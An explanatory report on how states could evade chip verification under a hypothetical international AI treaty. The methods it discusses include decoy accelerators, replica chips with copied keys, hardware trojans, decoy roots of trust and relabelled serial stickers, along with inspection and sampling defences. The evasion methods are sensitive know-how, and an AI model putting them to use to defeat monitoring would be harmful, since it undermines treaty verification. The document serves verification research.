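# Counterfeit and covertly modified AI chips under an international agreement

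## What counts as a substituted chip and why a treaty would care

Training and running the largest AI models takes thousands of accelerators, which are chips, such as data-centre GPUs, specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks. Many proposals for an international agreement on AI start with these chips because inspectors can count them, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide. No such agreement exists, but under these proposals a state would declare the identity, type and location of each of its accelerators, and inspectors acting for the other parties would check the declaration. Some proposals also call for governance features, which are functions in or beside a chip that report, log or limit its use.

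Inspectors visiting a data centre declared under an international agreement could miss chips that are not what the state declared, even if the racks are in their declared places, the serial numbers match, and every chip answers a digital query with a correctly signed report. Some of the chips might be shells that compute nothing, working copies from an unreported production run, or units with a small change in the circuit that does the reporting.

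How much substitution matters depends on what the treaty requires. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers a hypothetical agreement under which states must fit AI chips with certain features, including a unique identifier, and keep an international organisation informed of where the chips are. The two main violations it names are having many advanced chips at undeclared locations and having many that lack the required features. Substitution could help a state commit either one, but only if it involved many chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on uses of thousands of chips over several months, and a handful of swapped chips makes no difference at that scale. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that a rule based on a threshold of computing power has to specify which chip types inspectors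 track, so the drafters would also have to decide which chips count.

Small numbers of substituted chips are generally harmless, but there is at least one exception. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a case in which a single modified chip gets inside a protected group of chips and exposes the unencrypted data of everyone who relies on that protection.

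Doubt about whether chips had been substituted would be expensive even if nobody cheated. One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have states switch off their AI hardware, under continual checks, wherever verification cannot give sufficient assurance about its use. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), states that distrust chip monitoring would fall back on full visibility into every workload or, as a last resort, on powering chips down, which would forfeit the economic benefit of running AI models. An honest state therefore has its own reasons to want convincing evidence that its chips have not been substituted.

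### Decoys, replicas and modified chips

A decoy is a unit that looks like a declared chip but cannot do its work. The cheating state leaves it in the rack and moves the genuine chip elsewhere. For example, a state might declare 10,000 accelerators, then ship 1,000 of them to a secret site and fill the gaps with decoys. It would still own 10,000 working chips, but inspectors could watch only 9,000 of them. Anyone who tried to run a real computation on a decoy would discover it, so decoys would be safest where chips aren't expected to run, such as in a warehouse or a data centre that the treaty has forced to power down.

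A replica is a working chip made separately to pass as a declared model. If the same state fills its 1,000 gaps with replicas, it has 11,000 working chips under a declaration of 10,000, and the declared site still produces what it should. The state could instead send the replicas straight to the secret site and leave the declared one alone, but it gains from the swap if the genuine chips are better than the replicas, or if the replicas lack a governance feature that the genuine chips have.

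A state that modifies a chip does not need to move any hardware. The chip follows the declared design except for a covert change. Engineers call this change a hardware trojan if it alters the circuit's behaviour, often only under chosen conditions. The state gains a governance feature that reports falsely, such as a meter that undercounts operations or a log that omits some of them. The change need not touch the security circuit. Baker and colleagues warn that a well-vetted security block could be present on the chip without being functionally connected to the rest of it. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) similarly point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that even a security module that works perfectly gives worthless output if its input is corrupt.

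Modified chips could also go unnoticed among compliant ones. Baker and colleagues describe a cluster in which most chips log their activity while a few exchange data without logging it. They suggest that each compliant chip require a certificate from its neighbours showing that they run the required protocol. This should stop a chip with no certificate, but it might not stop a modified chip that has a valid one.

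### From design file to data centre

Engineers describe an accelerator's circuit in a hardware description language, which resembles a programming language. Software translates the description into a netlist, the list of the circuit's components and connections, and then into a layout, the geometric pattern used to make the circuit on silicon. A hidden function added to the original description becomes part of the official design, so every chip carries it. Someone could also add one later, to the netlist or layout, after inspectors have read and approved the description. Inspectors could rerun the translation as a check, but Baker and colleagues say the software may not produce the same result twice. They also cite an Amazon figure of 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores working in parallel on a single modern design, so a rerun could take a lot of computing power.

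The layout then goes to a chip factory, or fab, which may belong to a foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs). The fab uses patterned masks to build the circuit on silicon wafers one layer at a time, with up to 100 layers in modern chips. It would produce modified chips if someone altered a mask, or replicas if it used the correct masks for an unreported production run.

In the next step, packaging, the manufacturer cuts the wafer into pieces called dies and joins the computing dies to memory through an interposer, a base layer that carries signals between them. These parts can be separated, so someone could rebuild a package with an inferior or altered die. O'Gara and colleagues mention reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that reconfigured consumer graphics cards for AI work in data centres. Those workshops were not deceiving any inspector, but they suggest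 that ordinary industrial workshops can rebuild AI hardware in quantity. A possible defence is pairing, in which components compare identifiers and stop working if placed in a new combination.

Factory testing mainly checks for manufacturing defects, so a chip with a trojan that stays dormant until a particular trigger would probably pass. Chips that fail testing are also a concern, because a chip that looks right but does not work needs little change to serve as a decoy. This is one argument for a registry that would track each chip from fabrication through deployment to destruction, a system that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares to nuclear material accountancy.

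The chip also acquires a secret key, from which it derives its digital identity. O'Gara and colleagues prefer that the chip generate the key itself. The weaker practice is to generate the key outside the chip, copy it in and delete the original, because everyone else must then trust that the original was deleted. Anyone who keeps a copy can give a replica a genuine chip's identity.

Even after genuine chips are delivered to the data centre and installed, they can be replaced with decoys at any time if nobody is watching. A focused ion beam, a laboratory tool that deposits or removes material at very small scales, can also alter a finished chip.

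Inspectors could work at several of these points. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates physical inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs as highly feasible, with less than a year of preparation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* counts fewer than two dozen facilities worldwide that, as of 2023, could make chips more advanced than the 14-nanometre generation. Both assessments apply only to fabs that the inspectors know about.

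### What a signed report proves

Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity and about the firmware, the low-level software, that it is running. It rests on a pair of mathematically linked numbers. The private key makes signatures, and the public key lets anyone check them without being able to make new ones. Under a treaty it could work like this:

1. At enrolment, the first recording of the chip, its public key goes into a registry beside its serial number. The private key stays inside the chip.
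2. At each start-up the chip computes a hash of its firmware, a short digest that changes if the firmware changes.
3. The inspectors send the chip a fresh random number, so that a recording of an earlier answer is useless.
4. The chip signs the random number and the hash together with its private key.
5. The inspectors check the signature against the registered public key, and the hash against a reference value for the approved firmware.

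If the check succeeds, whoever answered could use the private key after the random number was sent, which is very hard to fake. Concluding that the answer came from the declared accelerator also requires assuming that no one has copied the key out of the chip or kept a duplicate from the factory. A replica with a copied key produces valid signatures too.

Trusting the content of the message requires a separate assumption, because the signature shows only that a key-holder signed this hash, not that the circuit computed the hash correctly or that the approved firmware controls the rest of the chip. A modified chip with a legitimate key could sign the expected value whatever it was running. Baker and colleagues note that malicious firmware can do something similar on unmodified hardware, because firmware usually takes part in attesting to itself. The reference value is also questionable if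 it comes from a designer the inspectors do not trust. In that case, Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides produce the value jointly by emulating a compliant start-up on a system that keeps each side's secrets.

More frequent challenges help, up to a point. Harack and colleagues describe "liveness pings", challenges that arrive every few seconds, so that an operator has little time to remove hardware and tamper with it. They say the scheme requires that the inspected state has not copied the keys. More generally, they expect attestation to be robust provided that the hardware holding the key is intact. Treaty inspectors cannot assume this, because they are trying to establish whether the hardware is intact.

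### Same unit, declared design, hidden functions

Asking whether a chip is genuine can mean asking whether it is the same unit as before, whether it follows the declared design, or whether that design is free of hidden functions. The answers to these three questions are largely independent, as a few typical cases show.

| Case | Same unit as enrolled? | Follows the declared design? | Design free of hidden functions? |
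|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy put in place after enrolment | No | No | Does not arise |
| Replica from the genuine layout | No | Yes | As for the genuine chip |
| Chip modified at the fab, before enrolment | Yes | No | Possibly |
| Chip with a backdoor in the official design | Yes | Yes | No |

Sameness is the easiest of these to check, and the tools can be simple. Harack and colleagues mention gluing glitter to the chip and photographing it, since nobody can reproduce the random pattern. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) points to the International Atomic Energy Agency's tamper-evident seals as the leading precedent. A physically unclonable function, a circuit that turns tiny manufacturing differences into a repeatable response, might do the same job electronically. But these methods only show that a chip is the one first recorded, so a chip that left the fab with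 a trojan would still pass.

Baker and colleagues split the task of checking a chip against its declared design into two steps. The first is to show that the manufactured layout matches the claimed layout, and the second is to show that the claimed layout corresponds to the claimed netlist with nothing added. The established way to do the first is delayering, which destroys the chip by removing and imaging its layers one at a time. Harack and colleagues know of no non-destructive technique that could image the tens of billions of transistors in a leading chip, and of no way to prove that two such chips are identical. A clean result for one chip therefore doesn't, strictly speaking, show that another is clean, so inspectors have to rely on random samples and the probabilities they provide.

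A chip that matches its declared design exactly can still contain a backdoor if the design does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore has inspectors evaluate the design for backdoors as well as test a small random selection of finished chips against it. Backdoors are hard to find because a trojan can be tiny relative to the whole chip. O'Gara and colleagues observe that the growing complexity of chips makes it harder for attackers to find the circuits they want to alter, but also harder for defenders to find the alteration. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility that a designer understates what a chip can do, so that a state with the declared number of chips has more computing power than it reported. Inspectors can check this approximately by comparing the new chip's performance with that of known devices.

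### When designer, manufacturer and operator act together

Much of the technology these proposals rely on is already in commercial use. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes how Apple uses on-chip mechanisms to keep unauthorised applications off iPhones and how Google uses them to confirm remotely that the chips in its data centres are uncompromised. In each case the company doing the checking either designed the product or owns it, and the attacker is an outsider or a customer. Under a treaty the attacker may be the chip's user, and CNAS cautions that commercial versions generally do not aim to stop a well-resourced attacker who has physical access to the hardware. O'Gara and colleagues trace this gap to the field's history, in which a major purpose of chip security was to protect the user.

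The problem is worse when the inspected state has its own chip industry. According to Baker and colleagues, hardware-security research often assumes that the designer is on the defender's side and that the manufacturer or the assembly-and-test company is untrusted. A design firm that suspects its foundry can compare the finished chip with its own files, which serve as a golden reference (a version known to be correct). But if the designer, the manufacturer and the data-centre operator all answer to one government, inspectors receive their reference files, test results and keys from the party they are inspecting. Agreement among the three is then much weaker evidence than agreement among independent firms.

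It is uncertain how capable such a state would be, but the public record gives a rough lower bound. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who used a laptop to break a certified Intel security module in 2020, and Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 across its and AMD's secure-computing technologies. These flaws were accidental, and most were found by people with far fewer resources than a government. They are weak evidence of how well a deliberate trojan would stay hidden. Harack and colleagues conclude that unrestricted physical access by a great power undermines any governance scheme built into hardware, but add that a given state is not guaranteed to succeed against a given chip.

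CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. A state that wants to keep the benefits of a treaty while breaking it belongs in the covert setting, because it will spend heavily but, unlike an open attacker, needs to avoid being caught. Inspectors can therefore help by making exposure likely, even if substitution remains possible. The number of people who must keep the secret depends on the method. Replicas require the silence of workers on a production line, whereas decoys might involve only a few technicians at the data centre, and a backdoor in the official design might involve only part of the design team.

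## The view that random physical inspection is enough

A state that wants to cheat in secret has reason to fear inspectors who choose for themselves which chips to examine. One view is that regular checks on a random sample of chips would expose any substitution large enough to matter. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, made much of the case for such checks as part of a proposal for enforcing rules on large training runs. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.)

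Shavit concedes that an owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its attestation. But most hardware attacks damage the chip, and Shavit expects it would be nearly impossible for the owner to hide this damage from someone who later examines the chip, especially if it comes in tamper-evident packaging.

Inspectors also have a good chance of catching a large violation, because it involves many chips and they need to find only one. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* adds that the compliant chips must not vastly outnumber the others. Shavit would treat an owner's refusal to produce a chip as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit, so the owner would gain little by refusing.

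### Shavit's inspection step by step

Shavit designed the inspection to catch forbidden training, so it relies on records the chips make beforehand. At random moments, firmware on each chip copies the part of the neural network in the chip's memory and records a hash of the copy. The owner can't swap in harmless data just before a recording, because nobody knows when the next one will come. The owner must also keep a full account of each training run for comparison with the hashes.

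Inspectors then pick chips at random from a directory of everything the state owns. They can go to the data centre or have the chips sent to a neutral site, which might suit an owner who does not want inspectors in the building. For each chip, they do the following:

1. They check that the serial number is the one they asked for. Manufacturers often burn this number into the chip, where inspectors can read it both physically and electronically. A match should show that the owner still has the chip and has not secretly resold it.
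2. They extract the hashes from the chip's logs and compare them with the owner's account of its training runs.
3. They look for physical tampering with the logging mechanisms, including the one that makes the chip accept only approved firmware.

A decoy should fail as soon as inspectors try to read anything from it electronically. A replica with a copied serial number and key could pass every step unless its construction looks different. A modified chip might also pass, since its serial number is genuine and it may have been writing false logs since it left the fab.

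Reading a serial number only from a label gives inspectors little assurance. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro, a server manufacturer, and two other people with conspiring to divert $2.5 billion worth of servers containing Nvidia chips. According to Fortune (2026), the alleged scheme used a front company in Southeast Asia and a warehouse of thousands of fake servers to fool auditors, while the real buyers were in China. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) reports that, according to the indictment, two participants used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers in preparation for a US Commerce Department check in December 2025. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty. If the allegations are true, the decoys were crude, and switching on a few would have shown that they were fake.

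Some attacks are more likely to leave traces than others. Cutting into a package or rewiring a circuit should leave marks. But Shavit also mentions side-channel attacks, which can steal a chip's keys by measuring physical by-products of its computation, such as timing, and need not damage anything. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes checking for tampering as easy if the chips already have good tamper-evident features, but many chips in use may not have them.

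### Missing, extra and altered chips

Shavit's procedure starts from a list of declared chips, so it can't find a chip that is missing from the list. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* describes separate inspections for chips that have left a site, chips that should not be there, and altered chips.

In a diversion inspection, inspectors name a random sample of the chip identifiers that a facility claims to hold, and the operator shows them the matching chips. An operator with missing chips could claim that they were shipped out yesterday, so the proposal sets a minimum period that each facility must keep a chip. Decoys are made to pass this kind of inspection, so inspectors have to test the chips as well as look at them. They should also keep each chosen chip in view from the moment they name it, or the operator could fetch a genuine one from elsewhere.

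In an undeclared item inspection, inspectors start with a building and count the chips in its server rooms, read the identifiers of some, and search the areas that supposedly contain none. They compare the building with its declared plans to find any secret rooms, and they watch the exits in case someone moves chips during the search. This could find replicas, or genuine chips that the state has swapped for decoys, but only if the state keeps them at a site the inspectors know about.

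Tampering inspections would also use random sampling, to check whether anyone has interfered with the chips. Some would take place soon after production. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests that inspectors at fabs could also take chips midway through production to confirm that they have the required mechanisms. The earlier layers of an unfinished chip are easier to inspect because later layers do not yet cover them.

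All of these visits leave gaps, since a state could install decoys the day after the inspectors leave. Random timing and short notice make this riskier, because the decoys must also pass the next inspection. Cameras would help too. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors claim that surveillance cameras filmed people moving the stickers (Fortune, 2026). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* would add cameras and perimeter controls if routine visits were too infrequent to catch chips being moved. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* goes further and requires continuous on-site verification of chip use at declared sites.

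Arms control offers precedents for both on-site inspections and continuous monitoring. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* notes that the New START treaty between the United States and Russia allowed 18 on-site inspections a year, while the earlier START I treaty also provided for continuous monitoring of specific facilities.

### How many chips inspectors need to examine

The chance of catching a substitution depends on the fraction f of chips that the state has substituted, the chance d that examining a substitute exposes it, and the number n of chips that inspectors examine.

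A chip picked at random is a substitute with probability f, and the examination exposes it with probability d. Each examination therefore has a chance fd of exposing a substitute and a chance 1 − fd of finding nothing. If the examinations are independent, the chance that all n of them find nothing is (1 − fd)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one substitute is what remains:

**1 − (1 − fd)ⁿ**

Suppose a state has declared 100,000 chips and substituted 1% of them. If examining a substitute always exposes it (d = 1), about 300 examinations give a 95% chance of catching at least one. If examining a substitute exposes it half the time (d = 0.5), inspectors need about 600. The table gives exact results for these and a few other cases.

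| Substituted chips | Declared chips | Chance that one examination exposes a substitute (d) | Examinations needed for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 299 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.5 | 598 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.1 | 2,995 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 2,995 |

If 1,000 chips are substitutes and the test is perfect, inspectors have to examine about 0.3% of the declared chips, whatever the total. They therefore have to examine ten times as many chips in a country with ten times the stock to catch a violation of the same size. If the violation grows in proportion to the stock, the number of examinations stays the same.

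Inspectors can also spread the work over several visits. If a state has substituted 1% of its chips and leaves the substitutes in place, examining 100 chips a month with a perfect test gives a 63% chance of catching at least one substitute in the first month and a 95% chance by the end of the third.

The formula overstates how many chips inspectors must examine, because it allows for picking the same chip twice. The error is negligible when they examine 300 chips out of 100,000, but large when there is only one substitute. Even with a perfect test, inspectors would have to examine 95,000 of 100,000 chips to have a 95% chance of finding a single modified one. Random sampling is therefore almost useless against the rare case in which one bad chip exposes the data of a whole protected group.

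The sample also has to cover everything the state declared, including chips in warehouses and switched-off data centres, where decoys are least likely to be discovered. Shavit points out that a government could make several companies each contribute a few chips to a forbidden training run. Inspectors who audited one company would then see only a small part of the violation. Shavit proposes sampling all the owners' chips as if they belonged to one owner, which requires many more examinations.

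### What a year of inspections would take

Shavit estimates how many inspectors it would take to monitor the whole world, assuming ten million AI chips, more than five times the global stock in 2022, each three times as fast as Nvidia's H100 data-centre GPU. The inspectors want a 90% chance of catching a training run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end. If the run lasts 30 days, it would occupy about 1,300 of these chips, or roughly one in 8,000. Each chip records a hash every ten days on average, so about 95% of the chips in the run would contain evidence by the end.

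On these assumptions, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. Shavit supposes that one inspector could check at least 1,000 a year, or about four per working day, particularly if the chips are brought to a central location. At that rate, the work would require about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021.

The estimate concerns forbidden training, but the arithmetic is the same for 1,300 substitutes among ten million chips if an examination exposes a substitute 95% of the time. If it exposes one only half as often, roughly twice as many inspectors are needed. The size of the violation has an even larger effect. Shavit calculates that, with ten million H100s in the world, catching a training run the size of GPT-3's, a language model from 2020, would take 2.4 million examinations a year. Catching the largest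 future run that Shavit considers, about 40,000 times the size of GPT-3's, would take 58 examinations a year.

These are quick checks, in which someone reads a serial number, copies the logs and looks for damage. The figure of 1,000 a year is an assumption, and Shavit recommends that companies practise inspecting chips in data centres, partly to get better estimates of the cost. Inspectors could not replace the quick checks with delayering, because it destroys the chip, and 232,000 such examinations would use up about 2.3% of the world's AI chips every year.

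*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* reaches a similar conclusion about cost from different assumptions. It supposes that there are 2.5 billion AI chips and that a serious violation would need between 10,000 and 100,000 of them for a year. A 90% chance of detection would then take between 58,000 and 580,000 examinations a year. The paper estimates that IAEA inspectors examine 140,000 items a year when they take inventories of nuclear facilities, about a quarter of the higher figure. Even assuming that each examination puts 100 chips out of use for a day, it finds the cost comparable to that of nuclear inspections. It describes all of these figures as extremely rough.

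Neither calculation accounts for false alarms. If one legitimate chip in 1,000 appeared to have been tampered with, perhaps because of a clumsy repair, 232,000 checks would produce about 232 false alarms a year, any of which could cause a diplomatic dispute. Inspectors would need a slower and more reliable test to settle these cases.

### When every chip carries the same change

The formula assumes that each examination is an independent chance to notice something wrong. This assumption is reasonable if inspectors miss some substitutes because they are hurried or the light is poor, since they can compensate by examining more chips. But it is wrong if the test cannot detect the change at all.

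If a state's fab adds the same trojan to every chip it makes, inspectors will find no scratches or broken seals, because nobody tampered with the chips after they were finished. The serial numbers are correct, and the logs look correct because the trojan is in the circuit that writes them. Inspecting a larger sample does not help, because if the first chip passes, the next thousand will pass for the same reason.

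The formula can be adjusted to show how much this matters. Let q be the chance that the test is capable of detecting this kind of change. The chance of catching at least one substitute becomes:

**q × [1 − (1 − fd)ⁿ]**

The chance of detection can never exceed q, however many chips the inspectors examine. If they think there is a 50% chance that their test can detect the trojan, then q = 0.5, and even 600,000 examinations would give them at most a 50% chance of catching it. In the earlier example, where the test had an independent 50% chance of missing each substitute, 600 examinations were enough for a 95% chance of detection. Inspectors therefore need to know both how often a test fails and whether it fails on random chips or on a whole class of changes.

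Shavit's argument about physical traces covers only attacks on chips that were uncompromised when they left the fab, so it does not answer this objection. Shavit recognises that a supply-chain attack could undetectably disable or falsify the logging, and says that fully solving this problem is beyond the scope of the paper. He adds in a footnote that further difficulties arise if the chipmaker, who writes the firmware, colludes with the chip's owner to build in a backdoor. Inspectors cannot rule this out when one government controls both the chipmaker and the owner.

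Shavit's partial remedy is to use open-source designs for the part of the chip that holds its keys and checks its firmware. Google's OpenTitan project has produced one, and inspectors who distrust the chipmaker could check it for backdoors themselves. But they could not tell from the design whether the fab followed it, and it covers only a small part of an accelerator.

### Examining a few chips much more closely

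Supporters of random inspection can reply that inspectors could run quick checks on a large sample of chips and send only a few of those to a laboratory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes a similar approach for new chips, in which inspectors would confirm that a small number of randomly selected chips from the fab follow the intended design. A few experts from each country would do the work under strict security to protect the chipmaker's secrets. The proposal is meant to withstand a state that might spend billions of dollars on evading verification.

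Inspectors need to choose the chips themselves, because the state would otherwise submit clean ones. The main strength of a universal trojan is that every chip carries it, which also means that any chip the inspectors pick will contain it. One examination is therefore enough if it can detect the trojan, which depends on what imaging can show. Even if each examination had only an independent 50% chance of success, five would give a 97% chance of finding the trojan.

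Inspectors could therefore combine 300 quick checks, which would probably catch a state that had replaced 1% of its chips with decoys, with five laboratory examinations, which would probably catch a state that had put a detectable trojan in all of them.

The combination of quick checks and laboratory examinations does much worse if the state modifies only 1% of its chips and the quick checks cannot detect the modification. Examining five chips in the laboratory would have about a 5% chance of including a modified one. To raise this to 95%, inspectors would have to examine about 300 chips there and, if the examination is destructive, lose all of them. That is only 0.3% of a stock of 100,000, so the expense might be tolerable if the stakes were high.

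Modifying such a small fraction of its chips would also cause problems for the state. A change to a mask affects every chip made with that mask, so the state would need a second set of masks and a separate production run, and it would have to mix the modified chips with the clean ones. It could instead alter finished chips one at a time, but Shavit expects this kind of attack to leave visible damage. The state would also gain less, because only 1,000 of its 100,000 chips would be free of the treaty's limits.

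Inspectors could make the state's choice harder by keeping some of their tests secret. Shavit makes this point about training records: an owner has to commit to a false account before knowing how inspectors will test it, and the IAEA likewise does not disclose all of its methods for detecting nuclear activity. Similarly, a state has to finalise a chip's trojan before production and may be unable to change it for years, so it would need to be confident that the trojan could survive tests it had never seen. This should deter a cautious state, but inspectors still would not know whether their tests would work.

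Comparing finished chips with the intended design cannot expose a backdoor in the design itself. Inspectors would have to read the design to look for one, and selecting chips at random does not reduce how much they have to read.

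## The view that a state's own chips need their whole design checked

A chip can match its official design and still contain a backdoor, so some researchers conclude that inspecting finished chips is not enough when the designer answers to the inspected state. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors obtain the design, confirm that the chips follow it, search it for hidden functions and deal with whatever they find. Harack and colleagues are more pessimistic about checking finished chips, and expect that rival states would have to build advanced chips together to trust them.

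All this work is necessary only if inspectors rely on what a chip reports about itself. Baker and colleagues see a large benefit in such reports, because a chip has direct access to the code it runs and the data it processes, whereas a device outside the chip has to infer them.

Harack and colleagues argue that a digital claim is usually only as credible as all the layers of hardware and software beneath it. When a chip reports how many operations it has performed since the last inspection, for example, a counter in the circuit produces the number, firmware reads the counter, and a security block signs the result, so on this view all three need checking. The main exception they allow is for certain cryptographic proofs, which anyone can check without knowing anything about the machine that produced them, but a signed counter reading is not a proof of this kind.

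### Disclose, match, search and repair

Baker and colleagues propose applying four steps to a chip's circuits, software and firmware. The table shows what each step contributes, using the example of a hidden circuit that stops the operation counter whenever a particular 128-bit number appears in the chip's data.

| Step | What it establishes | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose the design | What the chip is supposed to contain | Inspectors have no reference for the chip and would have to reverse-engineer it |
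| Match the silicon to the design | That the sampled chips contain the disclosed circuit and nothing else | The state discloses a clean design and manufactures the one with the hidden circuit |
| Search the design | That the disclosed circuit has no hidden function the searchers could find | The hidden circuit is in the disclosed files, and every chip matches them |
| Repair or exclude | That a known fault no longer affects verification | Inspectors know that the state can stop the counter but still depend on it |

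Disclosure could mean publishing the design or building the relevant parts from open-source components. Baker and colleagues also mention using a designer and foundry that the inspectors trust, as the US Department of Defense does through its Trusted Foundry Program. Doing so would avoid much of the problem, but a state that has spent heavily on its own chip industry may well refuse to depend on someone else's.

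To check that chips match their disclosed design, inspectors would delayer a random sample, reconstruct the circuit from images and compare it with the design files. Whether imaging is good enough and fast enough for this is a separate question. Baker and colleagues list the comparison as an open research problem. Chip companies have had little reason to develop a method for outsiders, because a customer who trusts the designer can leave the comparison to the designer.

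Inspectors could also oversee manufacturing, which is closer to what Harack and colleagues have in mind. If both sides watched the chips being made, they would depend less on samples. But watching would not help with a backdoor in the design unless both sides had also helped design the chip or had studied the design.

The third step, searching the design, is difficult because ordinary tests are poor at finding a deliberately hidden function. The counter would behave perfectly until it received the right 128-bit number, and there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible numbers. A tester who tried a trillion every second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all.

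People who read the design and think like attackers have a better chance. Academics interviewed by Baker and colleagues suggested that hardware companies rarely ask leading security laboratories to attack their products, and even companies that pay outsiders to find flaws seldom offer more than $100,000. Harack and colleagues propose developing the verification technology in the open and paying substantial prizes to anyone who finds an important flaw. They argue that this could test the technology more intensely than even the great powers could easily do themselves.

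The remedy for a fault depends on where it is. The designer can patch software and most firmware, but not the circuit or any first start-up code that the fab has written permanently into the chip. If a fault can't be patched, Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors stop relying on the hardware or use methods that don't depend on it.

Patches create another problem because the designer normally holds the key that approves new firmware. A dishonest designer could pass the first inspection and add a backdoor in the next update. Baker and colleagues think it may be feasible to revoke the designer's key and let the inspectors approve updates instead. The chip would then reject any update they had not approved, provided its circuit enforces the revocation. Inspectors would have to confirm this when they check the design, and they would also have to review each update before approving it.

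### Proving that a small block is correct

Formal verification is a way of searching a design without testing every input. Engineers specify a property that the design must have, for example that the counter rises by one whenever the arithmetic unit completes an operation and never falls. Software then tries to prove that the property holds for every input. The software may succeed, or it may find a sequence of inputs that violates the property, which in this example would include the secret 128-bit number. It may also run out of time or memory before reaching an answer.

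The main reason to start with a small block is that verifying a larger one may run out of time or memory. A circuit with n bits of storage can be in 2ⁿ states, so every extra bit doubles the number. With 100 bits there are about 10³⁰ states, and a large accelerator stores hundreds of millions of bits. Verification software exploits regularities in the design to avoid checking each state individually, but the difficulty still tends to grow quickly with size.

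O'Gara and colleagues favour separate security modules for this reason. Such a module does little more than encrypt and decrypt data, sign messages and check signatures. Formal verification could show that some known classes of attack on it are impossible. They doubt that anyone could obtain such proofs for every component in all relevant circumstances, so they would concentrate on the components that matter most for security.

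Work on software gives some reason to think a whole design can be checked. In 2009 researchers published seL4, which Baker and colleagues cite as the first industrial-strength, general-purpose operating system with a formal proof that its code was correct. They also point to open-source hypervisors, programs that keep different users of a machine apart, which have tens of thousands of lines of code, compared with millions in Linux. They warn that formal verification takes a lot of labour and is hard to apply to complex designs, though progress in AI could reduce the labour.

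A proof covers only the properties that someone thought to write down. The block could pass and still leak its key through its power consumption if nobody had required otherwise. Small blocks have also failed in practice. One hardware-security expert told Baker and colleagues that security researchers had broken the guarantees of every dedicated security module they had got hold of. These were mostly commercial products rather than formally verified ones, so the record is not decisive, but it suggests that being small does not make a block secure.

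In practice, leading accelerators may also lack a suitable block. Baker and colleagues note that Nvidia's accelerators use a broader-purpose processor for security functions instead of a region of the chip devoted entirely to them. A treaty that relied on a small, provable block would probably require new chips.

### The decoy root of trust

A root of trust is the part of a chip that holds its secret key and checks its firmware, so confidence in everything else the chip reports depends on it. Inspectors could study an open-source root of trust such as OpenTitan long before it appeared in any accelerator. But in the finished chip, it could be what Baker and colleagues call a decoy, a security block included only for show.

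A state could include an exact copy of an audited block in its accelerator. The block would measure and sign its own copy of the approved firmware at every start-up, while the rest of the chip ran different firmware from another part of memory. Inspectors could read the block's design, prove it correct and find it in the silicon without noticing anything wrong, because the fault would be in the wiring around the block.

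Baker and colleagues say that inspectors would need to confirm that the root of trust is functionally incorporated into the rest of the chip. At a minimum, inspectors would have to show that the main processors cannot start without the root of trust's approval and that they run the same firmware it measures. If the root of trust also signs readings from an operation counter, inspectors would have to trace the counter's connections to the arithmetic units. O'Gara and colleagues say that the route data takes between components needs protecting as well as the components themselves.

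Inspectors could test some of this from outside the chip. They could pick a chip at random and try to start it with unapproved firmware, which the chip should reject, or run a computation of known size and compare that size with the counter's reading. A crude decoy would fail these tests. A more sophisticated one might keep the block properly connected until a hidden trigger disconnected it, and inspectors would have to trace the connections in the design to find that.

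Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could save time by imaging only certain components, such as a known security module. This would confirm that the module is present and unaltered, but the module could still be a decoy that controls nothing. Inspectors would also need to image its connections and make sure that no other circuit could bypass it.

How much of the chip this involves depends on what the block has to measure. Counting clock cycles requires few connections. Identifying which AI model is running might require access to much of the chip's memory, and O'Gara and colleagues say it is unclear how much access would be enough. They also note that each additional connection gives attackers another possible point of attack. A rule about the amount of computation therefore seems easier to verify than a rule about its content if inspectors have to rely on the inspected state's own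 chips.

Even a properly connected root of trust may check the firmware only at start-up. A state could pass the check and then run other firmware until the next check. Baker and colleagues suggest several defences, including a counter that goes up whenever the chip runs without approved firmware and randomly timed challenges that the chip must answer quickly.

### Clusters with compliant and non-compliant chips

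A chip that passes every check can still be used in a violation if it is in a mixed cluster, where some chips do not log their activity. Baker and colleagues point out that one of these could be a central processor (CPU), the general-purpose chip that directs the accelerators, and that it could send instructions to a compliant accelerator without logging them. They doubt the security of CPUs as well as AI chips, so the four steps would have to cover the CPU's design too.

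They suggest that, instead of chips demanding certificates from their neighbours, the main CPU could record the identity of every chip in the cluster and include the list in its reports, which would reveal any unauthorised addition or omission. A state could swap a chip after the first check, so the chips would also need to encrypt their traffic or challenge each other from time to time, or inspectors could install tamper-evident cameras.

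Encrypting data sent between chips requires hardware fast enough not to slow the chips down. O'Gara and colleagues report that Nvidia's H100 already has dedicated circuits for encrypting its link to the CPU, and that the much faster links between accelerators would probably need similar circuits.

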